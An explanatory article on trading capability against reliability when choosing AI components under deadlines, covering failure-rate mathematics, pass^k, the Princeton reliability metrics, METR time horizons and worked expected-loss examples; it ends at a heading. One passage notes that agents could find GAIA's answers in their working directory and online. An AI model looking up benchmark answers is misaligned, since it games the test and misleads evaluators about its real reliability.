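# Trade-offs between capability and reliability in choosing AI components for time-pressured deployment

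## Capability, reliability and the two kinds of deadline

People who build systems with AI components often have to choose between a component that performs better and one that fails less often. They seldom have as much time as they would like to make the choice or test it. Safety engineers have long studied the same trade-off in aircraft, reactors and railways. Most of their vocabulary also applies to language models and learned controllers, but some of their mathematics is a poor fit.

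A simple programming example illustrates most of the problem. *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of University of Illinois lecture slides based on the work of computer scientist Lui Sha, describes a student, Joe, who must write a routine that sorts a list. Bubble sort is easy to write but slow, because its running time grows with the square of the list's length, n. Quick sort is much faster, with a running time that grows roughly as n log n, but it is harder to write, and Joe has only a 50% chance of getting it right. A correct routine earns an A if it is fast and a B if it is slow, while an incorrect one earns an F.

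If Joe must pass, he should write bubble sort. With four points for an A, three for a B and none for an F, bubble sort earns him three points, while quick sort, which he has an even chance of getting right, earns him two on average. He would have to be 75% sure of quick sort to do as well with it on average. But for a list of a million items, bubble sort needs about a trillion steps and quick sort about 20 million. On a machine that does a billion steps a second, bubble sort takes about seventeen minutes and quick sort about a fiftieth of a second. If the list must be sorted within one second, bubble sort fails every time, so quick sort is better even if it works only half the time. The choice depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with a late one, and on how sure the builder can be of the faster routine.

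### Failure, severity and safety

A component is any part of a system that interacts with the other parts and can be treated as a system itself. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out this usage for computing generally. Language models, perception networks and motor controllers are all components. A component's *capability* is how well, how fast or over how wide a range of tasks it performs when it works. Its *reliability* is the probability that it does what is required, under stated conditions, for a stated time or number of uses.

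Nancy Leveson, in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), has an example that separates capability from reliability. A driver brakes too late and hits the car in front. The brakes worked as designed, but the situation required more stopping power than they had, which is a limit of capability. Brakes that are strong enough but do nothing one time in a thousand have a reliability problem.

Researchers define *failure* in different ways. Avižienis and colleagues count any departure from correct service, and they judge correctness by what the system is for, even where the written specification left something out. Leveson judges failure by the specified requirements. The two definitions lead to different conclusions about the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. When the lander's legs unfolded during the descent, they produced spurious signals, as expected. The onboard software treated the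 signals as touchdown, as its specification required, and shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air. No component failed by Leveson's definition, but Avižienis and colleagues would count this as a failure of service caused by a fault in the specification. Their broader definition suits AI better, because nobody can write down in advance what a language model should do with every request.

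Leveson treats the lander as a case of reliable parts in an unsafe system, where *safety* means the absence of accidents. A component can also be unreliable but safe. A railway signal that turns red whenever its wiring breaks may delay trains every week without endangering any of them. Engineers call such a design fail-safe because it fails into a harmless state. Leveson adds the example of a human operator who is unreliable, because they ignore a written procedure, but safe, because following it would have caused an accident.

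*Severity*, the harm a failure does, connects the two properties. Avižienis and colleagues call a failure minor when its harm is about as large as the benefit of correct service, and catastrophic when the harm is orders of magnitude larger. Making failures rarer can make them more severe. In Leveson's example, a stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but it does more damage because it bursts at a higher pressure.

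AI agents show the same split. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve language models on 73 emergencies in simulated light-aircraft cockpits, three times each. A run succeeded only if the model reached every goal without breaking a safety rule taken from the aircraft's handbook. The models gemini-3.5-flash and qwen3.7-max succeeded almost equally often, in 59.4% and 58.9% of runs. The Qwen model was more repeatable, succeeding all three times on 50.7% of the tasks, compared with 42.5% for the Gemini model. However, it broke a safety rule in about 21 of its 219 runs, while the Gemini model did so in one. Nearly all of the Gemini model's failures were procedures that it left unfinished without breaking a rule. An unfinished procedure could still be dangerous, for example when restarting a stopped engine, though the Gemini model had achieved the critical outcomes in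 about three quarters of its failures.

### Failure rates and the exponential law

For a component that runs continuously, engineers state a *failure rate*, written λ: the expected number of failures per hour, or per mile. If the rate never changes, the probability that the component survives to time t without a failure is

R(t) = exp(−λt)

This is the exponential law, which gives the chance of no failures in time t when failures arrive independently at a steady average rate λ. The average wait for a failure is 1/λ. Engineers call this the mean time to failure or, for things they repair and reuse, the mean time between failures.

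Mean life is easy to misread because, under the exponential law, most components fail before reaching it. NIST's *Exponential*, a page of the US standards institute's statistics handbook, gives the example of a component with a failure rate of 0.01 per hour, which has a 63% chance of failing within 100 hours. Its mean life is also 100 hours, so only 37% of such components last that long, and half fail within 69 hours. A later version of the University of Illinois slides gives the example of a component with a mean time to failure of ten years. Under the same law, it has a 90% chance of surviving its first year and a 22% chance of surviving fifteen years.

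When a system needs all its parts to work, their failure rates add. A perception module that fails 0.01 times an hour and a planner that fails 0.02 times an hour make a system that fails 0.03 times an hour, or about once every 33 hours.

Some components, such as an airbag or the system that shuts down a reactor, sit idle most of the time. A failure rate per hour means little for them, so engineers use the *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that the component fails when it is needed. If that probability is 0.001 and there are fifty demands a year, engineers should expect a failure about every twenty years. A language model that answers separate requests can be described the same way. If it handles each request correctly with probability 0.99, independently of the others, it gets through a hundred in a row 37% of the time. This matches the figure for NIST's component at 100 hours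 because the exponential law is the continuous form of the same repeated multiplication.

### Why software and learned models strain the law

The law assumes that the failure rate is constant, so a component that has run for a thousand hours is as likely to fail in the next hour as a new one. It also assumes that failures are independent, so one failure does not change the probability of another. NIST recommends the law for the flat middle of the "bathtub curve", after early defects have appeared and before parts wear out.

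Software fails when an input triggers a defect, not because it wears out, and it will fail again given the same input in the same state. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Bev Littlewood holds that a probabilistic approach is inevitable. Nobody knows when an input that triggers a defect will arrive, so a program's failure rate depends on its inputs as well as its code. A driving system's failure rate changes when it moves from dry motorways to a snowbound town, even though the code stays the same. Similar inputs also arrive in succession, as when a car stays in fog for a while, so failures cluster. The assumption that failures are independent is weakest for redundant components, where designers hope to benefit from it. Two hardware parts that each work 90% of the time give 99% reliability if they fail independently and only one is needed, but two copies of one program can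 fail on the same inputs and still give 90%.

Learned models share all this, and many add randomness by sampling their outputs. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) reports that in 22.5% of model-task pairs on Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents that use software tools, the model solved the task in some runs and failed in others. In the rest, every run had the same outcome. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) studied repeated runs in data from METR, a non-profit that measures AI agents on software tasks, and called the assumption of independent runs "certainly wrong". They found that 83% of the sets of runs were unanimous, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. Much of an agent's unreliability is therefore concentrated in particular tasks, where running it again helps little.

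Researchers disagree about whether an agent's failure rate stays constant over a long task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that it does if time is measured by how long a human would take. Under this model, each agent has a half-life equal to its 50% time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The model predicts that it would succeed 80% of the time on 19-minute tasks, while METR estimated that it reached that success rate on 15-minute tasks.

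In February 2026, Ord gave up the idea that AI agents fail at a constant rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a more flexible curve, exp(−(t/s)^k), to the same kind of data. The parameter s sets the time scale. When k = 1, the curve is the exponential law, with a constant failure rate, and a smaller k means that the rate falls as the task proceeds. Hamilton's values of k for AI agents clustered around 0.6. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) instead reports a failure rate that rises. Its figures call for some caution, because a reliability of 0.61 per step, multiplied over eight steps, gives 2%, while the paper projects 42%. Averaging over very unequal cases might explain the gap.

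The disagreement matters most to anyone who needs high reliability. If an agent completes ten-hour tasks half the time, it should reach 99% success on tasks of about nine minutes under the exponential law, but on tasks of about half a minute if k = 0.6. Ord calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows why curves of success against task length cannot establish whether an agent's failure rate changes during a task. Suppose half of all tasks have a constant failure rate of 0.1 per minute and the other half 0.001. An agent will complete 68% of the ten-minute tasks. A single constant rate would then predict 46% for twenty-minute tasks, but the true figure is 56%, so the rate seems to fall although it is constant within every task. Repeated runs help because the share of tasks on which two runs both succeed shows how much the tasks differ.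 In METR's earlier data release, Zhao's analysis of such pairs gives evidence against a constant or falling rate for all five of the strongest models. In the later release, this result disappears when only tasks with measured human times are counted, and the whole analysis needs assumptions that the data cannot verify. The exponential law remains a fair first estimate near tested task lengths, but it is a poor guide for extrapolating from them to the length at which an agent would succeed 99% of the time.

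### Run-time deadlines and release deadlines

A *run-time deadline* is the moment by which a running system must have an answer or an action. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish content failures, where the answer is wrong, from timing failures, where it comes too late or too early. Since a correct answer after the deadline is still a failure, a deadline makes speed a matter of reliability as well as capability. The quantity to compare is therefore the probability of an answer that is both right and on time. By that measure, Joe's bubble sort scores zero on the list of a million items because it misses the deadline, even though it never makes a mistake.

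A *release deadline* is the date by which a system must go into use. Avižienis and colleagues call it a schedule failure when delivery slips so far that the system would be obsolete or inadequate on arrival, and downgrading when a system arrives with less function, lower performance or lower expected dependability than its buyers required. Demanding too much reliability can itself cause such a failure. Their example is the AAS, which was meant to replace ageing American air traffic control systems and wasted $1.5 billion. Its first specification allowed three seconds of complete outage a year, which the new contract of 1994 raised to five minutes.

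Testing less to meet the date also leaves the builder knowing less about the component, though it does not by itself make the component worse. A component that fails on average once in a hundred hours will get through a hundred-hour test without a failure 37% of the time, so passing does little to distinguish it from one that fails once in ten thousand hours.

Haste can also raise the failure rate directly. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, cite an account of how NASA's accelerated Space Shuttle schedule left less time for testing and required maintenance. Before the loss of Columbia, Shuttle employees received screensavers counting down to the launch of Node 2, a part of the International Space Station. But Dulac and colleagues also point out that most high-risk systems would have to shut down if their operators had to resolve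 every uncertainty first. The Shuttle flew with more than 3,000 waivers for potential problems that nobody had fully resolved.

The Illinois slides use a rough model to explain why a near release date favours simple components. In the model, a component's failure rate rises in proportion to its complexity and falls in proportion to the effort spent on it. Halving the effort on the ten-year component lowers its chance of surviving the first year from 90% to 82%, while a component one tenth as complex that receives the full effort has a 99% chance. The formula is a postulate chosen to agree with common experience of software projects, so the direction of these effects deserves more trust than the numbers.

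Joe has four choices to make, and so does the designer of an AI system. He can choose the component, quick sort or bubble sort. He can add margin by starting the sort well before anyone needs the list, so that a slow run still finishes in time. He can build a backup, the solution in the slides, by running quick sort, checking the result, and switching to bubble sort if the check fails. And he can delay the release to spend another day testing quick sort, if the course allows it. These choices depend on one another, since a backup is useless without enough margin to run it. For a thousand items, bubble sort needs about a thousandth of a second, so almost any margin is enough. For a million, it needs seventeen minutes, and another day of testing may be the better choice.

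## How the reliability of an AI component is measured

Most benchmarks measure an AI agent's reliability with a single number, the share of tasks it completes in one attempt. This number doesn't show whether the agent would succeed at the same tasks again. For example, two agents could both score 50%, one by completing the same half of the tasks every time and the other by having an even chance on each task. A designer can limit the first agent to the tasks it completes, but can't rely on the second for any of them.

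### Repeated runs of the same task

Running each task several times distinguishes the two agents. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all k succeed. With one attempt, both agents score 50% on both measures. With three, the steady agent still scores 50% on both, but the erratic agent scores 12.5% on pass^3 and 87.5% on pass@3, since it fails pass@3 only when all three attempts fail. Pass@k suits work where someone can check several attempts and keep a good one, while pass^k suits a component that has to work every time.

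Evaluators estimate pass^k by counting the groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. If an agent succeeds in three of five runs, the runs form ten possible pairs, and both runs succeeded in three of them, so pass^2 is estimated at 30%. Squaring the 60% success rate would give 36%, but this method overestimates pass^2 on average. Only one of the ten pairs contains two failures, so pass@2 is estimated at 90%.

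In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran Agent S3, a program that operates a desktop computer using GPT-5, ten times on each task in the OSWorld benchmark. Pass@10 was about 78% and pass^10 about 36%, so the agent succeeded every time on about 36% of the tasks, never on 22%, and sometimes on the other 42%. Over three runs, its average success rate was 57.6% and its pass^3 was 45.4%. If it had a 57.6% chance of success on every task in every run, its pass^3 would be only 19%, so much of the unreliability is concentrated in particular tasks, as in METR's data.

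Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed the randomness from three smaller models' choice of words by making decoding deterministic, with mixed effects on reliability. Pass^3 rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen. Cosmetic changes to the screen lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 61.2% to 55.7%.

Rewriting the tasks to state what counted as success had a larger effect, raising GPT-5's pass^3 from 45.4% to 57.6% and Claude's from 61.2% to 67.3%. Some of the measured unreliability therefore came from vague requests, which an agent may reasonably interpret differently each time. However, the researchers took their clarifications from the scripts that graded the tasks, and users rarely have anything that exact.

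### The Princeton metrics

Pass^k measures how often an agent succeeds on all k attempts at a task, but not how it fails. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose twelve metrics, each running from 0 to 1, that cover four dimensions of reliability. They chose these dimensions after reviewing practice in aviation, nuclear power, cars and process control. Consistency means behaving the same way when conditions are the same, and robustness means holding up when they change. Predictability means that the agent's confidence matches its results, and safety means that its failures do limited harm.

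| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate over repeated runs of a task |
| | Mix of actions | Similarity between runs in how often each kind of action occurs |
| | Order of actions | Similarity between runs in the sequence of actions |
| | Resources | exp(−v), where v is the average ratio of standard deviation to mean for cost, time and similar quantities |
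| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with injected tool failures, divided by normal accuracy |
| | Environment | The same ratio with altered data formats and tool interfaces |
| | Prompts | The same ratio with reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | Chance that a successful task has higher stated confidence than a failed one |
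| | Brier score | 1 minus the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity when it does break one |

The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of it because an average would hide rare disasters. But their separate safety score is also an average, so an agent that does the worst possible harm in 1% of its tasks, and none in the rest, scores 0.99.

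The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the team used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted every task five times. The team also reworded each task five ways, injected faults into 20% of tool calls, and asked the agents after each task how confident they were. They used GPT-4o to judge whether agents had broken any rules.

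In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but overall reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. The researchers conclude that 24 months of new models brought small gains in reliability, moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. The latest models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, followed this pattern. Scores also depend heavily on the tasks. GPT-5.5 has a consistency of 0.84 on one benchmark and 0.61 on the other, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model.

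The size of the gap between accuracy and reliability depends partly on the scales. The reliability scale is compressed, since even an agent that states 50% confidence in everything gets a Brier score of 0.75. Comparing distances from a perfect score is fairer, and by that measure reliability still lags behind accuracy, but by less than in the raw figures. Between the least and the most accurate agent, the shortfall in accuracy drops by about three quarters, from 83 points to 20, and the shortfall in reliability drops by about half, from 0.31 to 0.15.

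An overall score of 0.87 also does not mean an agent works 87% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their score is not reliability in the classical sense, the probability of working without failure. Measuring that would require an agreed definition of failure, a known mix of tasks and fixed operating conditions, and AI agents have none of these yet. Nobody can therefore use the score in the exponential law or compare it with a target failure rate.

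The separate metrics are more useful to a designer. Three agents on the tracker have accuracies between 79.0% and 80.0%, but their discrimination scores are 0.66, 0.65 and 0.54, where random confidence would give 0.5. A designer who plans to accept only an agent's most confident answers would benefit much less from the agent scoring 0.54, although it is the most accurate of the three. For a system with a run-time deadline, resource consistency matters more. Resource consistency scores range from 0.68 to 0.81, so on an average task an agent's use of time, money and calls varies between runs by roughly 20% to 40% of the mean.

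The scores for robustness to faults deserve less weight because the test may have exposed agents to few faults. Most models scored close to 1, and Rabanser and colleagues infer that they cope well with technical failures. But in their published pseudocode, the test program itself retries each faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of recovery, so only about one injected fault in ten would remain. If the experiment ran as published, agents encountered failures in about 2% of their calls rather than 20%.

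The final version of the study also closed several leaks. The agents had been able to find GAIA's answers in a file in their working directory and in copies of the benchmark online, and file paths had revealed the benchmark's name. An agent that looks up the answers will seem both accurate and consistent, so such leaks distort reliability scores as well as accuracy.

### Whether consistency is independent of capability

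Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of raw accuracy, but for outcome consistency this claim has to be reconciled with a correction they made after their preprint. The original formula divided the variance of an agent's results on a task by the largest variance possible at that success rate, then subtracted the ratio from 1. When results are only pass or fail, both variances equal p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. The researchers also used an estimator that inflates the measured variance by a quarter when there are five runs. The ratio was therefore 1.25 for every task with mixed results, and the program replaced the resulting negative score with zero. As a result, an agent that succeeded four times out of five received the same score as one that succeeded three times.

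Princeton's account of the mistake blames the estimator. Changing the estimator alone would not have been enough, because the ratio would then have been exactly 1 and the score still zero. The formula works now because it divides by 0.25, the largest spread possible at any success rate:

1 − p(1 − p)/0.25 = (2p − 1)²

Four successes out of five now score 0.36, and three out of five score 0.04.

The repair lets capability affect the measure, which dividing by the largest spread at the agent's own success rate was meant to prevent. Under the new formula, an agent that always fails scores 1, as does one that always succeeds. Across a whole benchmark, the average score equals (2a − 1)² + 4V, where a is the agent's accuracy and V is the variance of its success rates between tasks. An agent that is right 80% of the time therefore scores at least 0.36, while the minimum for one that is right half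 the time is zero. The effect is visible in the tracker, where the least accurate agent, at 16.7%, has an outcome consistency of 0.80, the fifth highest of the 15. The lowest score, 0.55, belongs to an agent with an accuracy of 50.3%.

This dependence complicates the finding, reported by Rabanser and colleagues, that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a problem. But smaller models also fail more consistently, which raises their consistency scores. The researchers give a similar explanation for why some models become more consistent on GAIA's harder questions.

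The Brier score has the same weakness. Suppose an agent cannot predict which tasks it will fail and always reports its true average success rate as its confidence. It scores 0.75 if it succeeds half the time and 0.84 if it succeeds 80% of the time. An agent that always fails and always reports a 0% chance of success scores 1.

To the related objection that capable enough models would be reliable anyway, Rabanser and colleagues reply that two models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, and that a model which fails on a fixed set of tasks is easier to deploy safely. This is a good reason to use the metrics to compare agents of similar accuracy. For choosing between a strong agent and a weak one, pass^k is safer, because an agent that always fails scores zero.

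Consistent failures are manageable only if someone knows where they occur. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 current models on analysing industrial data, with checks along the way that could show the data to be unfit for the next step. At the decision points compared, the models took the right route 92% of the time when the check passed, but only 19% of the time when it failed. In 272 of the cases where the agent should have stopped or changed course, it had reported the check's result correctly, yet it took the wrong route in 201 of them. The checks pass in most real projects, so a user could work with such an agent for a long time before discovering this weakness.

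### How reliability changes with the length of the task

Both of Princeton's benchmarks consist of fairly short tasks. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested ten open models on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, sorted by how long a person would need, from under five minutes to over two hours. Each model attempted every task three times with each of two control programs, for 23,392 runs in all. With the simpler control program, the average success rate fell from 76.3% on the shortest tasks to 52.1% on the longest.

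The kind of work mattered as much as its length. As tasks got longer, a score that gives credit for partly finished tasks fell from 0.90 to 0.44 for software work, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 for document work. Khanal and colleagues attribute this to the number of steps. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls from an agent, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. Human working time is therefore only a rough guide to how many chances an agent has to make a mistake.

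Rankings also changed with task length. GLM-4.5 Air had the highest success rate on the shortest tasks, at 94.9%, but came fourth on the longest, at 66.7%. Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B were almost level on short tasks, at 75.8% and 74.7%, but on the longest tasks Qwen succeeded 34.3% of the time and Llama 54.5%. A designer who tested only short tasks would have had no reason to prefer Llama. Khanal and colleagues call the order on the longest tasks a "reliability rank", but it is based on average success in single runs, so it measures capability on long tasks rather than consistency.

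They also conclude that for most models success falls faster than a constant failure rate would predict, but their figures only partly support this. They predict a model's success rate on tasks of 30 minutes to two hours by raising its success rate on short tasks to the fourth power. Eight of the ten models do better than this rule predicts.

Khanal and colleagues also measured breakdowns, in which an agent stops making coherent progress. They detected breakdowns in 19% of DeepSeek V3's longest runs and 13% of MiniMax M2.5's, although these were among the strongest models. No other model exceeded 4%. They attribute this to strong models attempting more ambitious strategies, which sometimes spiral out of control. The detector's design may also explain the result. It measures how varied five consecutive tool calls are and, at the threshold they chose, flags a breakdown only when the calls include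 at least four different tools. It would therefore miss an agent that keeps repeating one useless call, and might flag one that switches sensibly between tools.

Three runs per task are enough to show that results vary, but not to establish high reliability. An agent with a 90% success rate will pass all three runs 73% of the time, and one with a 99% success rate will do so 97% of the time, so three passes do little to distinguish the two. Even the average success rates, each based on 99 tasks, have margins of error of up to about ten percentage points.

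Usage quotas and the program around the model can both affect reliability scores. In the study's trial run, three models on free accounts used up their daily quotas after finishing the short tasks, which inflated their apparent success rates by up to 15%. Changing the program by adding a simple notepad for the agent's memory did not improve any model's results on long tasks, and it lowered Kimi K2.5's partial-credit score from 0.85 to 0.71.

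### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

A time horizon combines task length and success rate in one figure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives horizons for leading agents at 50% and 80% success. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times on each task and fits a single curve of success against the logarithm of the time each task takes a human. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates.

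If an agent fails at a constant rate, as in Ord's half-life model, its 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times its 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came fairly close to this ratio, but Claude Opus 4.5 did not. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR put its 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, a record at the time, and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. The constant-rate model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. Older models also had 80% horizons of about 27 minutes, so Opus 4.5 offered almost no improvement to a designer who needed 80% success.

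The gap widens at higher success rates. Under a constant failure rate, Opus 4.5 should succeed on 90% of tasks that take about 44 minutes and 95% of tasks that take about 21 minutes. The type of curve METR uses, drawn through the two published points, gives about 7 minutes and 2 minutes instead. Both sets of figures are extrapolations, and the true values could differ a good deal from either.

A failure rate that falls during a task would produce such a gap. To match the gap, the more flexible curve that Hamilton fitted would need a k of about 0.48. Zhao reports Hamilton's estimates of k as 0.6 to 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for humans, so humans show an even wider gap than Opus 4.5. Zhao's argument about such curves implies that a mixture of easy and hard tasks of the same length could also explain the gap.

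An 80% horizon also doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time or fails occasionally on all of them. Opus 4.5 might always succeed on four fifths of 27-minute tasks and always fail on the rest, or it might have an 80% chance on each. Its pass^3 would be 80% in the first case and 51% in the second. METR runs each task several times, so its data can help to distinguish the two.

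Newer 50% horizons are longer but less certain. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a revised set of tasks, and most of the new values fell within the earlier margins of error. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is 12 hours, but *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that the confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving too few failures to locate its limit.

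METR's chart later reached 16 hours with Claude Mythos Preview. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected that a 50% success rate is a low bar and irrelevant to reliable performance. He noted that the 80% version of the chart shows much lower values and that nobody has data at 95% or 99%. His objection also implies that the 80% horizon should be easier to measure for strong models, because they still fail many of the existing tasks too often to reach 80%.

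Anyone with a release deadline can use the gap between the two horizons to estimate roughly how long to wait. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the original study, found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. If the 80% horizon grows at the same pace, it would reach any given length about 11 months after the 50% horizon did, assuming a constant failure rate. With a gap as wide as Opus 4.5's, the delay would be about two years. Faster doubling would shorten both delays in proportion.

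Even that may be optimistic for work outside a benchmark. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compared such forecasts with OpenAI's figures on how its staff use AI. The length of task that AI could handle with 80% success in OpenAI's real work grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Naam attributes this to benchmarks favouring tasks that a program can mark right or wrong, while real work is messier. A designer should therefore test an agent on a sample of the tasks it will do, running each several times.

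## Comparing a fast component with a dependable one under a deadline

Once a designer has measured how often each component fails, they still have to decide how much each kind of failure matters. A late answer may cost little and a wrong one a great deal. The usual method is to multiply the probability of each kind of failure by its cost, add up the results, and choose the component with the smallest total:

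expected loss = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + …

A late answer counts as another kind of failure when totaling the losses from each component. The loss from a late answer is the loss caused by whatever the system does when it has no answer.

### A landing example

In an invented example, a drone loses a motor and must choose an emergency landing site within 2 seconds. If it has no site by then, it opens a parachute and comes down wherever the wind takes it. A fast site selector picks an unsafe site 1% of the time and gives no answer 2% of the time. A slow selector picks an unsafe site only 0.01% of the time, but it is late 15% of the time. If a safe landing costs nothing, a parachute descent costs D and an unsafe landing costs U, the expected losses are

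fast: 0.01U + 0.02D

slow: 0.0001U + 0.15D

Over 1,000 emergencies, the slow selector leads to 130 more parachute descents than the fast one and about ten fewer unsafe landings, or about 13 extra descents for each unsafe landing avoided. The slow selector is therefore better when an unsafe landing is more than about 13 times as bad as a parachute descent (0.0099U > 0.13D).

A tighter deadline favours the fast selector. If the slow selector were late 40% of the time and the fast one's figures stayed the same, the break-even would rise to about 38. If a looser deadline cut the slow selector's lateness to 2%, the slow selector would be late no more often than the fast one fails to answer, so it would always be the better choice.

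The drone could also use neither selector and open the parachute at once, which incurs a loss of D every time. With the 2-second deadline, the slow selector is better than this only if an unsafe landing is less than 8,500 times as bad as a parachute descent.

| Slow selector late | Fast selector best if an unsafe landing costs | Slow selector best | Parachute at once best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | under 38 descents | 38 to 6,000 | over 6,000 |
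| 15% | under 13 descents | 13 to 8,500 | over 8,500 |
| 2% | never | under 9,800 | over 9,800 |

The slow selector's rate of unsafe picks is the hardest of these numbers to measure because such picks are so rare. The rate hardly affects the choice between the two selectors. If it were 0.1% instead of 0.01%, the break-even would move only from 13 to 14. It matters much more when the designer is deciding whether to trust any selector at all, because the point at which the drone should ignore both would drop from 8,500 to 850.

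The fast selector gives a correct answer by the deadline in 97% of cases and the slow one in 85%. Comparing those two figures, as with Joe's sorting routines, is enough only when all failures are equally bad. The example also leaves out the options of adding a monitor to veto unsafe sites and delaying the drone's release until the slow selector is quicker.

### Measuring lateness and quality together

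The calculation assumes that a parachute descent does the same harm in every emergency, but the emergencies that slow the selector down may be those where a descent does the most harm. Suppose a tenth of emergencies happen over towns, where the harm from a descent is 5.5, and the rest over open country, where it is 0.5, so the average is still 1. If the slow selector is late in 60% of the town emergencies and 10% of the others, it is still late in 15% overall, but the average harm from its lateness rises from 0.15 to 0.375 per emergency. If the fast selector's missing answers are spread evenly across all emergencies, the break-even rises from 13 to about 36.

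Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026), in *Late but Valuable*, found a similar pattern in a language model. They asked Claude Haiku 5.5 to accept or reject laboratory samples in synthetic decisions whose exact value they could calculate. Accepting a good sample earned 1, accepting a bad one lost 1, and rejecting either earned almost nothing. A late answer counted as a rejection. With a 60-second deadline, the model's thinking mode, which can reason before answering, earned 0.123 more per decision than its fast mode, which answers directly. With a 2.1-second deadline, only about half of the thinking answers arrived in time, and the advantage shrank to 0.005.

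A second experiment, with 1,200 new decisions, showed that the deadline was removing the most valuable answers. Thinking answers that met the 2.1-second deadline were worth about 0.05 more than rejection on average, while late ones were worth 0.25 more. Multiplying the on-time rate of 45% by the average value of all thinking answers, 0.16, predicts a gain of 0.073 per decision, but the mode delivered only 0.023. When every answer is valid, the size of this error is

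t(1 − t)(v_late − v_on time)

where t is the share of answers that arrive on time and v is their average value. Of the thinking answers that met the deadline, 96% had used no thinking at all.

Comparing only similar decisions reduced the error, but the prediction was still about twice what thinking mode delivered. Barazandeh and colleagues again found an overestimate when they repeated the experiment with 300 decisions. Fast mode was ahead in the main experiment, but thinking mode was slightly ahead in the repeat. The evidence is therefore stronger for measuring value and lateness together than for preferring either mode.

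A designer also has to measure lateness across the whole system. In a laboratory, the clock starts when a measurement arrives, before the software sends its request to the model. When the researchers included the time spent preparing and spacing out requests, typically 4.6 seconds, almost every answer in both modes missed the 2.1-second deadline. Load on a shared server also made answers late. When simultaneous requests to a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, rose from 8 to 56, the share of its thinking-mode answers that met a 45-second deadline fell from 79.2% to 1.4%.

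The best model can change with the deadline. In a comparison of four models on 480 decisions with a 2.1-second deadline, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in its fast mode delivered the most value, 0.284 per decision. Opus 5.5 delivered 0.047, but would have delivered 0.454 if all its answers had arrived in time. At deadlines of 4 seconds or more, a faster version of Opus at twice the price did best.

Speed can make up for poor decisions only up to a point. *StreamDecisionBench* (2026) measures how much of the time a model's current decision is right as the situation changes. A fast model, Jev, beat the slower models Luna, Terra and Astra by 6 to 13 points, although its untimed accuracy was 27 to 38 points lower. Turning off reasoning raised Terra's score because it still made good decisions, but lowered Luna's because its untimed accuracy fell by 46 points while its answers came only about a second sooner.

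*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) varied difficulty and time pressure separately in three video games. The games keep moving while the model thinks and apply a default action if it has not chosen one. Agents that planned at length scored 0.92 out of 1 with plenty of time per move, but 0.05 with an eighth as much time. Agents that answered quickly met the time limits, but their score fell from 0.89 on easy games to 0.15 on hard ones. A designer who tested only easy games, or only slow ones, would choose the wrong agent for a game that is both hard and fast.

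### One attempt or a thousand

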